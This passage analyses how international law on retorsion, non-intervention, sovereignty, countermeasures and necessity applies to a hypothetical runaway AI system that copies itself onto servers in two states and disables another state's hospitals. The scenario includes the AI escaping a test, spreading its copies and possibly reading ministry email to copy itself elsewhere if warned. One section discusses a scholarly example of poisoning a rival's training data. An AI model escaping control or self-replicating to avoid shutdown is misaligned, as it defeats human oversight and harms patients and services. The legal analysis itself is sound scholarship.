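A claim for compensation would take years, but B needs A to act within hours. In the meantime, B can put pressure on A without using force. Some forms of pressure break no obligation, so B needs no legal justification for them, while others would be unlawful if A had not broken the law first.

### Unfriendly acts that break no obligation

B may accuse A in public, recall its ambassador, expel A's diplomats or suspend talks. These are acts of retorsion, meaning unfriendly but lawful acts, and B may take them even if A is doing everything it can. The International Law Commission's commentary on the countermeasures chapter of the Articles on State Responsibility also mentions embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. But an embargo is retorsion only if no treaty forbids it, and most states have joined trade agreements that restrict embargoes.

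| Step by B | Obligation it might break | Exception B could use |
|---|---|---|
| Accusing A in public | None | Not needed |
| Suspending talks | None, unless a treaty requires the two states to consult | Rarely needed |
| Blocking traffic from A at B's own border | Promises to let A's companies sell services in B | Telecommunications rules on dangerous traffic; health and security exceptions in trade law |
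| Banning chip exports to A | The general ban on export restrictions in trade law | Security exception |
| Ordering B's cloud companies to stop serving A | Usually none in world trade rules, but perhaps a bilateral agreement | Whatever that agreement provides |

If a cloud company in B ends a contract with A's company for its own reasons, that is private conduct and raises no issue between the two states.

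Blocking traffic is probably the most useful of these steps because it directly protects B's hospitals, but a system with servers in several countries can attack through a state that B has not blocked. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, lets a member cut off private traffic that appears dangerous to its security. A member may also suspend all international services if it immediately notifies the other members.

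Restrictions on chip exports are harder to justify. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, generally prohibits bans on imports and exports, but Article XXI lets a member protect its essential security interests in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In a 2019 dispute over Ukrainian goods crossing Russia, a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel held that panels may check whether such an emergency exists. The United States maintains that each government decides this for itself.

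If A were concealing the source, B could plausibly call the resulting crisis an emergency of this kind. If A were cooperating, B would do better to rely on a separate exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health. That exception would be a poor basis for a chip ban, because the copies in A already have the chips they need.

Governments have interpreted the GATT's security exception, Article XXI, broadly before. After Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands in 1982, the members of the European Community, Australia, Canada and New Zealand imposed trade sanctions at Britain's request, including a temporary ban on Argentine imports. Other GATT members disputed that the exception covered the ban. The European states also suspended agreements on textiles and on mutton and lamb, which the exception did not cover, so they needed a different justification for those suspensions.

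### What counts as prohibited intervention

Even where no treaty stands in the way, pressure can become prohibited intervention. The definition comes from *Nicaragua v. United States*, the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities* judgment of 1986. Intervention is unlawful if it meets two conditions:

1. It bears on matters that each state may decide freely, such as its political and economic system or its foreign policy.
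2. It uses coercion to influence those choices.

American support for the contra rebels met both conditions. The United States had also stopped its aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 per cent and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court did not regard any of this as a breach of the principle of non-intervention. It did find that the embargo violated a 1956 friendship treaty between the two countries. B could therefore impose heavy sanctions on A without intervening in its affairs, but the sanctions might still break a treaty.

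The Court did not say exactly how much pressure amounts to coercion. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, quotes the Dutch government's description of coercion as compelling a state to do something it would not do voluntarily. Taken literally, that would include any sanction that worked. Schmitt's own test is narrower and fits the 1986 judgment better. It requires pressure to go beyond influence, to the point where a reasonable state in the same position would no longer regard the choice as a real option.

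By this standard, B may demand that A shut the system down, because A remains free to refuse. In most cases, A also remains free to refuse if B backs the demand with a threat of ordinary trade sanctions. It would be different if B threatened to disable A's electricity grid unless A closed its AI laboratories.

B may likewise ask to inspect the company's data centre, but may not carry out the inspection against A's will. In 1946 the British navy swept mines from Albanian waters without permission, partly to secure evidence for the *Corfu Channel* case. The Court rejected Britain's claimed right to do this and remarked that such a right would be reserved for the most powerful states. If B broke into A's servers for evidence of where the system came from, A could cite that passage against it.

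### Whether AI development is a domestic matter

A might answer every demand by saying that its AI industry is its own business. This is generally right, because choosing which industries to promote is part of choosing an economic system. But Schmitt points out that a subject stops being purely domestic to the extent that international law regulates it. Yang (2025) writes in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* that the principles of sovereignty, non-intervention and due diligence already set basic obligations for states that develop military AI. Civilian research is less directly tied to other states' security, but due diligence does not depend on whether the danger is military.

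The answer therefore depends on what B demands. A must stop a system on its territory from injuring patients abroad if it reasonably can, so whether to stop the copies is not a matter it may decide freely. A may decide freely whether to give up advanced AI altogether, unless it has accepted a treaty that says otherwise. A demand for inspections is closer to the second case, because no general rule obliges a state to admit foreign inspectors. A may refuse them even when it has to stop the harm.

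This distinction works less well before an accident. A rival could argue that every powerful model endangers other countries, so none of A's research is a domestic matter any more. If that argument were enough, the first condition would protect very little, because governments can say the same about biotechnology, nuclear power or large banks. A specific danger, such as a model that has already broken out of a test, supports a much stronger claim than the general risks of AI.

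### Sabotaging a rival's AI development

In a chapter for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered how far a state could go against a rival's AI when nothing has gone wrong. In their example, the United States secretly corrupts the data that Chinese developers use to train their models (data poisoning), so that the models learn the wrong things.

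The authors find no rule that makes sabotage unlawful in itself, and compare it to espionage in this respect. Data poisoning would be unlikely to amount to a use of force. Whether it was prohibited intervention would depend on its intended result. It might be coercive if the United States corrupted the data to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected choice, but a carefully limited operation might not be. The authors say they are not advocating such operations.

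They also look for a justification in China's own conduct and mostly find none. Developing AI is extremely unlikely to be an armed attack, and in most cases it is not a prohibited intervention against the United States either. A government that sabotaged a rival's laboratory merely to stay ahead therefore could not call the sabotage a countermeasure, and would have to show that it broke no obligation.

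Sabotage is harder to justify than the summary suggests, because the summary covers the rules on force and intervention but not a separate rule of sovereignty. Corn had argued in a 2017 article with Robert Taylor that no such rule restricts cyber operations. Many governments disagree and would regard an operation that ruined a laboratory's systems as a violation of sovereignty, whatever its purpose. Data poisoning is also a strange remedy for loss of control, since a model trained on corrupted data may behave in ways its developer did not expect. Some strategists want to threaten sabotage as a deterrent, which raises the question of when a threat of force is lawful.

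### Whether entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty

In 2018 Jeremy Wright, then Britain's attorney general, said that sovereignty is a fundamental principle but that no specific rule derived from it forbids cyber operations short of prohibited intervention. On this view, B's officials could enter a server in A without breaking international law, as long as they neither coerced A nor used force. Most governments that have published a view think sovereignty is also a rule that a state can violate. *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Kułaga, 2024) counts 27 states that have stated a position individually, besides the 55 members of the African Union, which did so jointly.

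| Position | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Sovereignty is only a principle | Britain; Australia and Israel come close to this view |
| Some operations without consent may be unlawful, but it is unclear which | United States |
| Unauthorised access, or any effect on the territory, is enough | African Union, Brazil, China, France |
| The operation must cause more than minor harm | Canada, Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany |
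| Loss of function or interference with data can be enough without physical damage | Costa Rica, Norway, Sweden |

*Scenario 01*, a case study from the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, reports that Canada, Germany and the Netherlands expressly endorse the test in the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to cyber law by a group of experts whom Schmitt led. The test is based on damage in the target state and, separately, on interference with functions that only governments perform. China has moved towards broader claims. Its foreign ministry's *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026) announces a principle of "digital sovereignty" in addition to the cyber sovereignty China already promoted.

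States that reject the rule argue that nobody can say where a violation begins, and that a broad rule would turn many minor intrusions into breaches that governments would feel pressure to answer. Kułaga adds that the rule would also restrict these states' own operations. But "coercion" is hardly clearer, and without the rule, a state that suffered serious but non-coercive damage could not take countermeasures because there would be no breach. Schmitt considers the case for a rule stronger, and decisions of the International Court of Justice support this view, since they have found violations of sovereignty in ordinary physical cases. The British view would give states less protection online than offline, and Wright did not identify any state practice that would explain the difference.

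B's plan would fail most versions of the rule because it would cut A's emergency lines. Canada also lists health care, law enforcement and the services they depend on among the government functions that sovereignty protects. Of the positions that accept the rule, New Zealand's would help B most. It allows necessary defensive measures "with minimally destructive effects", so it might cover an operation that stopped the copies and left the telephones working.

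On the British view, A would have to prove intervention. Schmitt includes crisis management among the matters a state may decide freely, and A could argue that B had taken over the management of A's crisis. B would reply that it wanted to save its hospitals and had no wish to control A's decisions. Schmitt holds that intervention requires intent, so unintended damage to the telephone network would not be enough to prove A's case.

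A government's views on sovereignty and due diligence also tend to go together. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, Germany holds that territorial sovereignty gives a state both a right to protection from foreign interference and a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. If A held this view, it could object to B's intrusion, but it would have trouble denying that it had to stop the copies. Britain accepts neither sovereignty nor due diligence as a binding rule for cyberspace. If A shared Britain's views, it could deny that it had breached a duty of due diligence, but it could hardly complain that merely entering its servers was unlawful.

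### Countermeasures and the need for a prior breach

If a step does break an obligation owed to A, B can try to justify it as a countermeasure. Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions, one of which is that A has committed a wrongful act that injured B. Without such an act, neither serious harm nor a sincere belief that A is at fault is enough. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment "does so at its own risk".

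Schmitt reports that most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts agreed, because they feared that countermeasures would proliferate. A minority would have excused an honest and reasonable mistake, arguing that states need to be able to defend themselves. The majority's rule seems fairer, though it is harsh on a government with forty failed hospitals and five days of incomplete evidence. B chose to act, and excusing its mistake would leave A with no right to compensation for damage it had done nothing to deserve.

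A countermeasure must aim to induce A to stop its breach and repair the damage, not to punish A. Mexico failed this test when it taxed certain soft drinks and called the tax a response to American breaches of the North American trade agreement NAFTA. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal found that Mexico had not enacted the tax to make the United States comply. The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate, because other measures could have served that purpose without harming foreign investors.

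B may suspend an obligation that has nothing to do with AI. If A were concealing the source, B could suspend an aviation agreement, or freeze any of A's government funds that no immunity or treaty protected, until A disclosed what it knew. Such pressure may work slowly, but A could disclose the information within an hour.

Some treaties exclude countermeasures. The European Union has its own enforcement system, so a member may not suspend its EU obligations because another member has broken its own. WTO members need authorisation before they suspend trade concessions over a breach of WTO rules. It is less clear whether they may suspend concessions over a breach of another rule, such as a duty to warn. The European Communities called this a difficult question in the Mexican case. Suspending an aviation agreement would therefore often be safer than raising a tariff.

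Countermeasures must also be directed only against the responsible state. If B suspends a trade agreement with A, companies in other countries may lose business, but they have no legal claim if they had no rights of their own. In 2008 another tribunal held that NAFTA gave an American investor such rights, so even a proven American breach would not have excused Mexico's treatment of the investor. If B seized the property of A's AI company, and an investment treaty protected that company, B might owe it compensation even though A's government had broken international law.

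### Demand, notice and urgent measures

Before taking countermeasures, B must call on A to meet its obligations, notify A of its decision, and offer to negotiate. B can do all of this in one message. Under Article 52, B may skip the notice and the offer if it needs to take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights, but on the text of the article it must still call on A to meet its obligations. The commentary's example of an urgent countermeasure is a temporary freeze on assets that A might otherwise withdraw from B's banks.

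Several governments want more freedom than this in cyberspace. Schmitt reports that France, the Netherlands and the United States reject a duty to give notice where it would make the measure less likely to succeed, and that Britain objects that notice could reveal sensitive capabilities. A loss of control adds another reason for secrecy, because the AI system may be able to read the ministry's email, and a warning addressed to A could prompt it to copy itself elsewhere. B could reduce this risk by having its embassy deliver the message by hand.

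B must end its countermeasures once A has complied. It must also suspend them if the wrongful act has ended and the dispute is before a court that can make binding decisions, because B can then ask the court for interim orders. If A goes to court but leaves the copies running, B may continue. These rules do not help B if no court has jurisdiction over the dispute, which is common between states.

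### Proportionality, reversibility and absolute limits

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury, taking account of the gravity of the breach and the rights involved. The *Air Service Agreement* arbitration of 1978 applied this test leniently. France had refused to let the American airline Pan Am switch to smaller aircraft in London on flights from the US west coast to Paris. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. Neither side gave the tribunal enough evidence to compare the two measures precisely, but it did not find the American response clearly disproportionate, because the dispute also raised a principle that mattered for America's other aviation agreements. The Commission considers that the response hurt the French airlines rather more than France's initial action justified on economic grounds alone.

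The Court was stricter in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary had wrongly abandoned a treaty that required it and Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia then diverted most of the river into its own canal. The Court held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of a common resource. Both decisions looked beyond the financial loss. For B, the number of hospitals affected, the length of the outage and the importance of whatever B took away from people in A would all matter.

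As far as possible, B should also choose measures it can undo. It can easily unfreeze a bank account or reopen an air route, but erasing a company's records might do permanent damage, which would suggest that the measure was meant as punishment.

Article 50 sets limits that apply however serious A's breach is. Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force. A tribunal confirmed this in 2007 when it rejected Suriname's attempt to justify military threats as a countermeasure in a maritime dispute with Guyana. Countermeasures also may not violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other peremptory norms. B must respect the inviolability of A's diplomats, embassies and archives, so it could expel A's ambassador but not search the embassy's computers for evidence about the model.

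### Countermeasures by uninjured states

B may have the legal right to take countermeasures but lack the means. Suppose State D, an ally of B that the system has not attacked, has better hackers or buys more of A's exports. D is free to use retorsion, but it is disputed whether D may break its own obligations to A for B's benefit.

Past practice is inconsistent. In 1981 the United States and other Western countries suspended the landing rights of Polish and Soviet airlines after Poland declared martial law, without following the notice procedures in their treaties. In 1998 European governments banned Yugoslav flights because of the crisis in Kosovo. Britain at first intended to give the year's notice that its agreement with Yugoslavia required, but then stopped the flights immediately. It justified this on "moral and political grounds", which reads more like an excuse than a claim of legal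 right.

The 1986 judgment weighs against D. The Court said that Nicaragua's alleged acts could have justified proportionate countermeasures by the states that were their victims, but not by the United States as a third state. In 2001 the Commission found too little state practice to establish a clear right for third states to take countermeasures. Article 54 leaves the question open by referring only to "lawful measures", and it applies where the breached obligation protects a collective interest. A's duty not to harm B looks mainly bilateral, so D would have a better argument if the system threatened many countries at once.

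Some governments now want to settle whether uninjured states may take countermeasures in response to cyber operations. Delerue finds that only six states, Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland, unequivocally support some form of these countermeasures. France has rejected the idea, and Canada said in 2022 that it did not yet see enough support for it in practice. Canada did accept that a state may give technical help to an injured state that requests it. D could probably lend B engineers and software for a lawful countermeasure, but B would have to take the countermeasure itself.

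The supporters have a fair point, because a right that only well-equipped states can exercise is of little use to the others. But each additional state would judge for itself whether A was in breach and how far to go. Several foreign teams working in the same data centres could also obstruct A's engineers and each other.

### Disabling the servers in A and in C

If A is coping with the emergency as well as a reasonable government could, it has probably not breached any obligation. B's shutdown of the servers would then not qualify as a countermeasure, however urgent, careful and proportionate it was, because countermeasures require a prior breach. The same is probably true if A is willing to act but overwhelmed. B may also find out too late whether A is in breach. A's silence might mean that officials are hiding the source, or that the company has not told them. If B acted on a guess that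 officials were hiding it and they turned out to know nothing, B would be responsible for the damage unless it had another defence.

Suppose B can prove that A has concealed the source for five days. B can then respond to a breach, but an operation against the servers does not clearly serve the purpose of countermeasures, which is to press the responsible state to meet its obligations. Freezing A's funds puts that pressure on A's government, whereas disabling the copies does what A should have done itself. Schmitt accepts that an injured state may hack back to end an unlawful operation, and suggests that it may act against a private attacker if the host state has failed in its due diligence. A similar problem arose in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, where Czechoslovakia had gone ahead with its own version of the joint project, but the Court decided the case on proportionality and left the question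 of purpose open. B would have a better argument if it offered to restore the servers' connections as soon as A took over the containment.

The emergency telephone lines are the greater obstacle. People in A may die because they cannot call an ambulance, and Article 50 does not allow B to weigh fundamental rights against its own injury, so B cannot argue that forty hospitals outweigh a temporary loss of telephone service. The Commission's commentary also gives little support to the argument that B's human rights obligations do not extend to people in A. It quotes a UN committee's warning against inflicting suffering on the most vulnerable people in a country under sanctions.

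B would therefore need a narrower method, such as cutting the network connections of the listed machines and leaving the rest of the data centre alone. It should disconnect the machines rather than wipe them, which would also preserve the evidence. Notice matters because, with two hours' warning, A could move its emergency calls to another network. Secrecy would therefore make the operation harder to defend as proportionate. Even with these precautions, A might call the shutdown a use of force. If A were right, no breach by A could justify the shutdown as a countermeasure.

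None of this would justify B in disabling the servers in C. The concealment was A's wrongful act, not C's, so it excuses B only in relation to A. B also could not call the effects in C incidental, because it would be disabling machines there deliberately. C would have a claim even if B had aimed only at A and B's software had spread to C by mistake. Schmitt discusses such a case and concludes that a violation of sovereignty does not require intent.

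B should first ask C's government to have the rented servers disconnected, which might be as fast as a foreign cyber operation and much less likely to damage other customers' systems. If C breached its own duty by ignoring the request, B could consider countermeasures against C. If the hospitals could not wait that long, B would have to plead necessity, which does not require C to have done anything wrong.

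## Acting on a plea of necessity

B can still plead necessity if it cannot prove that A has broken the law, or if it also needs to disable the servers in C. Unlike countermeasures, which require wrongdoing by A, a plea of necessity depends on the danger to B.

The plea suits a runaway AI system because it does not require B to prove who released the system or whether a government is at fault, both of which B will struggle to prove. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) gives an example that resembles the variant in which A is willing but overwhelmed. Private hackers attack one state from the territory of another, which can do nothing to stop them. The host state has breached no duty, so the victim cannot take countermeasures, and governments disagree about whether it may use self-defence against attackers with no state behind them. The victim can still plead necessity. *Beyond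 Self-Defense and Countermeasures* (Schaller, 2017) observed that lawyers had long neglected the plea and concentrated on self-defence and countermeasures.

### The conditions in Article 25

Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility begins with a prohibition. A state may not invoke necessity unless it meets every one of these conditions:

1. It is protecting an essential interest. The International Law Commission's commentary leaves the term open, but states have used the plea to protect civilians and the environment as well as their own survival.
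2. A grave and imminent peril threatens that interest. The state must establish the peril objectively, and a fear that something might happen is not enough.
3. Breaking the obligation is the only way to protect the interest. A lawful alternative rules out the plea even if it is more expensive or less convenient.
4. The act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owes the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
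5. The obligation does not itself exclude the plea. Some treaties on the conduct of war do, because states wrote them for emergencies.
6. The state has not contributed to the situation. Only a substantial contribution counts.

Manton (2016), in *Necessity in International Law*, describes the state affected by the act as "a less imperilled State". The phrase summarises the fourth condition, that B may not rescue itself by putting A in comparable danger.

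### Distress and force majeure

A state can also rely on two related excuses when the other state has done nothing wrong, and the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration of 1990 shows their limits. In 1985, French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand. France agreed to keep two of them on the Pacific island of Hao for three years. New Zealand objected when France brought both home early, one for medical treatment and the other because she was pregnant and her father was dying.

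France pleaded force majeure, but the tribunal rejected the plea because complying had become harder, not materially impossible. B could not plead force majeure either, because it would be choosing to disable the servers.

France also pleaded distress, the excuse for officials who are saving their own lives or those of people in their care. The tribunal accepted this plea for removing the sick agent, but not for failing to send him back after he recovered, and rejected it for the other agent. Patients in forty hospitals are not in the care of B's network specialists, and the Commission's commentary places general emergencies under necessity. Distress also fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater peril, so the effect on A's emergency lines would be an obstacle to this plea too.

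### The Torrey Canyon

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil, ran aground on the Seven Stones reef off Cornwall, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. The reef lay outside British territorial waters, and the ship flew the Liberian flag. A Bermudian company owned the ship and BP had chartered it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Ships that Changed the Law*.

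After salvage crews failed to refloat the ship, the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil. Prime Minister Harold Wilson told Parliament on 4 April that the government's main aim from the first day had been to keep oil off the beaches (Hansard, 1967). Opposition members complained that it had waited eleven days before bombing. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, answered that scientists and oil experts had seen "an extremely complex problem with a highly doubtful outcome" (Hansard, 1967).

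The Commission cites the bombing as support for the plea of necessity, because Britain stressed the extreme danger, acted only after other methods had failed, and met no international protest. But Britain offered no legal justification at the time, although it was aware of the legal risk. According to a ministerial answer in Hansard, a government lawyer discussed the liability for setting fire to the ship with solicitors for its owners and insurers. The Commission calls the operation successful, but Griggs writes in *Extending the Frontiers of Liability* that the government ordered it in a "mistaken belief" about what it would achieve.

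The case helps B less than its fame suggests, because Britain destroyed an abandoned wreck on the high seas, outside any other state's territory, and put nobody's emergency services at risk. B would be interfering with working data centres on A's territory. The case does help B on one point, since it suggests that a state may act even if experts doubt its plan will work.

States then replaced the improvised excuse with a treaty. The convention, adopted on 29 November 1969 and in force since 1975, lets a coastal state take necessary measures on the high seas against oil pollution after a maritime accident. The danger must be "grave and imminent", according to LegaCarta's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas* entry. The IMO's page of the same name explains that the coastal state must first consult those affected, including the ship's flag state. In extreme urgency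 it may skip the consultation. If it does more than is reasonably necessary, it must pay for the excess damage.

An AI treaty could adopt most of this, including a right to act, a duty to consult and a penalty for excessive measures. But governments could agree to the 1969 rules relatively easily because they apply only on the high seas. Most servers are in some state's territory, and that state would have to agree in advance to let others disable them.

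### Why Hungary's plea failed

The leading judgment on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, a case about dams on the Danube. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned it that October, pleading a "state of ecological necessity". It feared for the river's wildlife, the groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the International Court of Justice confirmed that necessity is part of customary law and readily accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary, but it rejected the plea because three other conditions were not met.

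The peril was neither certain nor imminent. Most of the feared damage would have come slowly, and it depended on how the two states would run the power plant, which they had not yet decided. Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that nobody could evaluate the environmental effects without years of further measurements. The Court did accept that a peril far in the future can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable when the state acts.

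Hungary also had other ways to respond. To protect Budapest's water, it could have put gravel into the river below the dam or treated the river water. Both would have cost more, but the Court gave cost no weight. Upstream, Hungary could have used a dam on its own territory to control part of the flow. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also still under way.

Finally, Hungary had helped to bring about the situation. It had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked for the work to slow down in 1983 and to speed up in 1989, and stopped it three months later. The Court therefore did not need to decide whether Hungary had seriously impaired an essential interest of Czechoslovakia, which is the condition B would find hardest to meet.

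B's evidence of danger is much stronger than Hungary's, because its hospitals have already failed. The judgment is a more serious obstacle to a government that wants to disable a foreign laboratory before anything has gone wrong. A general prediction that advanced AI will one day escape resembles Hungary's forecasts, and the Court held that the "mere apprehension" of a peril is not enough to establish necessity.

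### What governments and the *Tallinn Manual* accept

The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal called the Commission's draft article on necessity "controversial", and some unease about it remains. But CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations (the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland) and none that reject it. Many other states have said nothing on the subject, which is only weak evidence that they agree.

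Several of these statements fit B's position closely. Germany and the Netherlands would let a state invoke necessity before it has established where an attack came from, though Germany adds that the state should keep trying to find out. The Czech and Dutch positions do not require physical damage. Norway gives an example close to what B might do in C, saying that a state may sometimes disrupt a hostile operation that runs on infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty. However, the hostile operation in Norway's example is itself "internationally wrongful", and an AI system that no state directs may not fit that description.

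Some states doubt that the plea will often succeed. Sweden expects it to be available "only rarely", and Germany warns against assuming too quickly that an interest is essential. France says that measures taken under the plea "remain peaceful".

Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* restates Article 25 for cyberspace. It allows a state to respond to a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, whether or not the peril is cyber, if this is the only way to protect the interest. The manual's experts thought the peril must threaten to destroy the interest or leave it "largely dysfunctional". They would also let a state act early if it had reliable intelligence and would otherwise lose its last chance to prevent the harm. That could matter on day 1, when the system might still be on a few servers.

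This last-chance reading goes further than the 1997 judgment, in which the Court asked for certainty about the harm and did not mention a closing opportunity to act. Schmitt led the work on the manual, so his article with Arimatsu is not independent support for it. The manual also does not analyse this kind of emergency. Liivoja and Väljataga (2021) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* that it mentions software that can act by itself but does not examine the legal implications.

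### B's argument for disabling the servers

B's case on day 5 would consist of six claims:

1. The hospitals are an essential interest of B.
2. Patients will remain in grave danger for the ten days that A needs.
3. Disabling the servers within hours is the only way to protect them.
4. The loss of A's emergency telephone lines would not seriously impair an essential interest of A.
5. B did not contribute substantially to the danger.
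6. The shutdown would not break a rule that excludes the plea, such as the ban on force.

A could hardly dispute the first claim. Arimatsu and Schmitt list health care among the interests all states share, and Germany considers protecting citizens from serious physical harm essential, regardless of the target.

The second claim is strong, but B also needs to show how many hospitals it has. The failure of forty would leave patients with almost nowhere to go if B has fifty, but ambulances could take most of them elsewhere if it has two thousand. A might also argue that the harm has already happened, since the Commission's commentary describes the peril as something that has not yet occurred. Arimatsu and Schmitt reply that it would make no sense to deny the plea to a state that is trying to limit continuing harm, and this seems right. B should still identify the harm still to come, such as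 operations that surgeons cannot perform before day 15 and further hospitals that the system could reach.

The gap between hours and ten days supports B's third claim but does not prove it. B can disconnect its hospitals from the internet, block hostile traffic at its border and restore computers from backups without breaking any obligation. It can also ask A to start with the machines that are attacking hospitals, which might cut the wait from ten days to two for the patients there. Most of the *Tallinn* experts thought that a state must also accept effective and lawful help from other states, such as the decryption of its locked files. A minority thought that it need only consider its own capabilities. The majority's view is closer to the commentary, which includes cooperation with other states among the alternatives.

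B must also show that the shutdown would work. Because turning off servers in A does not repair damaged computers in B, it helps only if the copies are still attacking or break into the hospitals again whenever staff restore the systems. If the copies in C could continue the attack alone, disabling those in A would harm A's population and achieve little. Arimatsu and Schmitt would judge B by what a reasonable state would do in its place, without requiring certainty of success. If two methods were about equally likely to work, B would have to choose the one that did less harm abroad.

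The fourth claim is the weakest. Emergency lines are as essential to A as hospitals are to B. Arimatsu and Schmitt conclude that a state cannot justify serious impairment by showing that it faced a far greater loss itself. The commentary is a little more favourable to B, because under it B's interest must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment of the competing interests. But Arimatsu and Schmitt's stricter reading is better, because the text of Article 25 sets a limit and does not provide for comparing casualties. B therefore cannot justify its action on the ground that forty hospitals outweigh one telephone network.

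B can try to make the impairment less serious by taking the same precautions that a countermeasure would need. An hour's outage at night, after notice to A, is less serious than an unannounced outage lasting days. The objection no longer applies if B can leave the lines working, but otherwise the plea probably fails against A.

The plea may succeed against C if C could not disconnect the rented servers in time itself and they support nothing more important than other customers' websites. B's action would then violate C's sovereignty and cause some commercial losses, but it would not seriously impair any of C's essential interests. So B could have a better excuse for acting against C, even though C is the state least connected to the accident.

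### B's own contribution to the danger

A might answer the fifth claim by pointing out that B's ministries and hospitals use the same company's AI products. Ordinary use should not count against B, since buying a popular product is at most a peripheral contribution. Similarly, Britain in 1967 owned part of BP, which had chartered the *Torrey Canyon* and shipped its cargo, and no state protested on that ground.

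B's plea would be weaker still if its government had ignored a warning about the software flaw that let the system in, or had connected the AI product to hospital networks and let it change them. The Court held that Hungary had contributed "by act or omission", so neglect can be enough. If B had secretly corrupted the company's training data and so made the system harder to control, the plea would almost certainly fail.

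Tribunals can disagree even on the same facts. After Argentina's 2001 economic collapse, foreign investors brought claims over its emergency measures. In *CMS v. Argentina* (2005), the arbitrators found that Argentina's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis and rejected its plea. In *LG&E v. Argentina* (2006), another tribunal found no proof that they had and excused the measures for about seventeen months, mainly under a clause in the investment treaty. B could not be sure how a tribunal would judge years of lax hospital security.

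### Uncertain evidence and self-judging states

To plead necessity, B does not need to know who released the system or whether A's officials are lying. It does need evidence that the danger is real, that the listed servers are causing it and that disabling them will help. The commentary allows some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. If B disabled a data centre that had nothing to do with the attack, the plea would fail even if B had acted in good faith, because the act could not have protected the hospitals.

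An old objection to the plea is that B would be the first to judge its own case. Germany invoked necessity when it invaded Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, and a government today could invent or exaggerate an AI emergency. The Court held in 1997 that the state concerned is "not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. In 2004 it rejected necessity as an excuse for the wall that Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory, because it was not convinced that the chosen route was the only way to protect Israel's interests. But often no court has jurisdiction over the two states, and then only other governments can judge the plea, through how they react.

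B could make those reactions more favourable by doing what the *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal expected of France when it pleaded distress. The tribunal expected France to genuinely seek the other state's consent first, and expected either that state to recognise the emergency promptly or France to prove it clearly. For B this would mean asking A for permission on day 5, recording the alternatives it tried, and publishing its evidence soon after the operation.

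If B lacked the skills for the operation, it might want its ally D to carry it out. Arimatsu and Schmitt explain that whether D may do so depends on an unsettled point of theory. If necessity makes the act itself lawful, D may help. If necessity only excuses B from blame for an act that remains unlawful, D has no excuse of its own.

### Whether necessity can excuse force

The *Tallinn Manual* records a disagreement among its experts over whether a plea of necessity can justify force. Some held that only self-defence or the Security Council's authorisation can justify force without the other state's consent. The others would have allowed force under the plea in limited circumstances, because a victim might otherwise have no lawful response to an attack that was too small for self-defence and that it could not attribute to a state. They noted that permanently disabling a system might count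 as force even if the operation destroyed nothing and hurt no one.

The first group has the stronger case. The commentary says that Article 25 is not intended to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate. If necessity could excuse force, a state that failed the strict test for self-defence could relabel its attack as necessity. Article 26 also bars any excuse for breaching a peremptory norm. Arimatsu and Schmitt argue that only the ban on aggression, not the wider ban on force, has that status. Many lawyers disagree, but the commentary's reasoning does not depend on this point.

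The bombing of the *Torrey Canyon* is a poor counterexample because nobody treated it as force against Liberia, even though Britain used military aircraft. B's operation would take place on A's territory and might kill people there, so A could much more plausibly call it force.

### When B must stop and whether it must pay

Under Article 27, a plea of necessity does not end B's obligation. The International Court of Justice has said that the duty to comply "revives" as soon as the state of necessity ceases. It can revive in stages. If A has cleaned half of the machines by day 8, B must stop blocking those and may keep blocking only the rest. B may not stay in A's network to watch for another escape or to study the model.

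Article 27 does not settle whether B must compensate A and C for material loss, but the commentary says that compensation is in some cases a proper condition for relying on an excuse, since a state could otherwise shift the cost of its own defence onto an innocent neighbour. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), Hungary conceded that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The International Court of Justice did not have to test that concession, and its press release reports that it ordered both states to pay for the damage their breaches had caused.

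The Argentine cases again disagree, this time about compensation. The *CMS* tribunal said that a successful plea would not have removed the duty to compensate, while the *LG&E* tribunal made the investors bear their losses for the period in which it accepted the plea. The 1969 convention on oil pollution requires payment only for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. That rule makes sense for a ship that is the source of the danger, and B could argue for it against A. But it would be unfair to C's other customers, who lost their servers although they had no part in the emergency.

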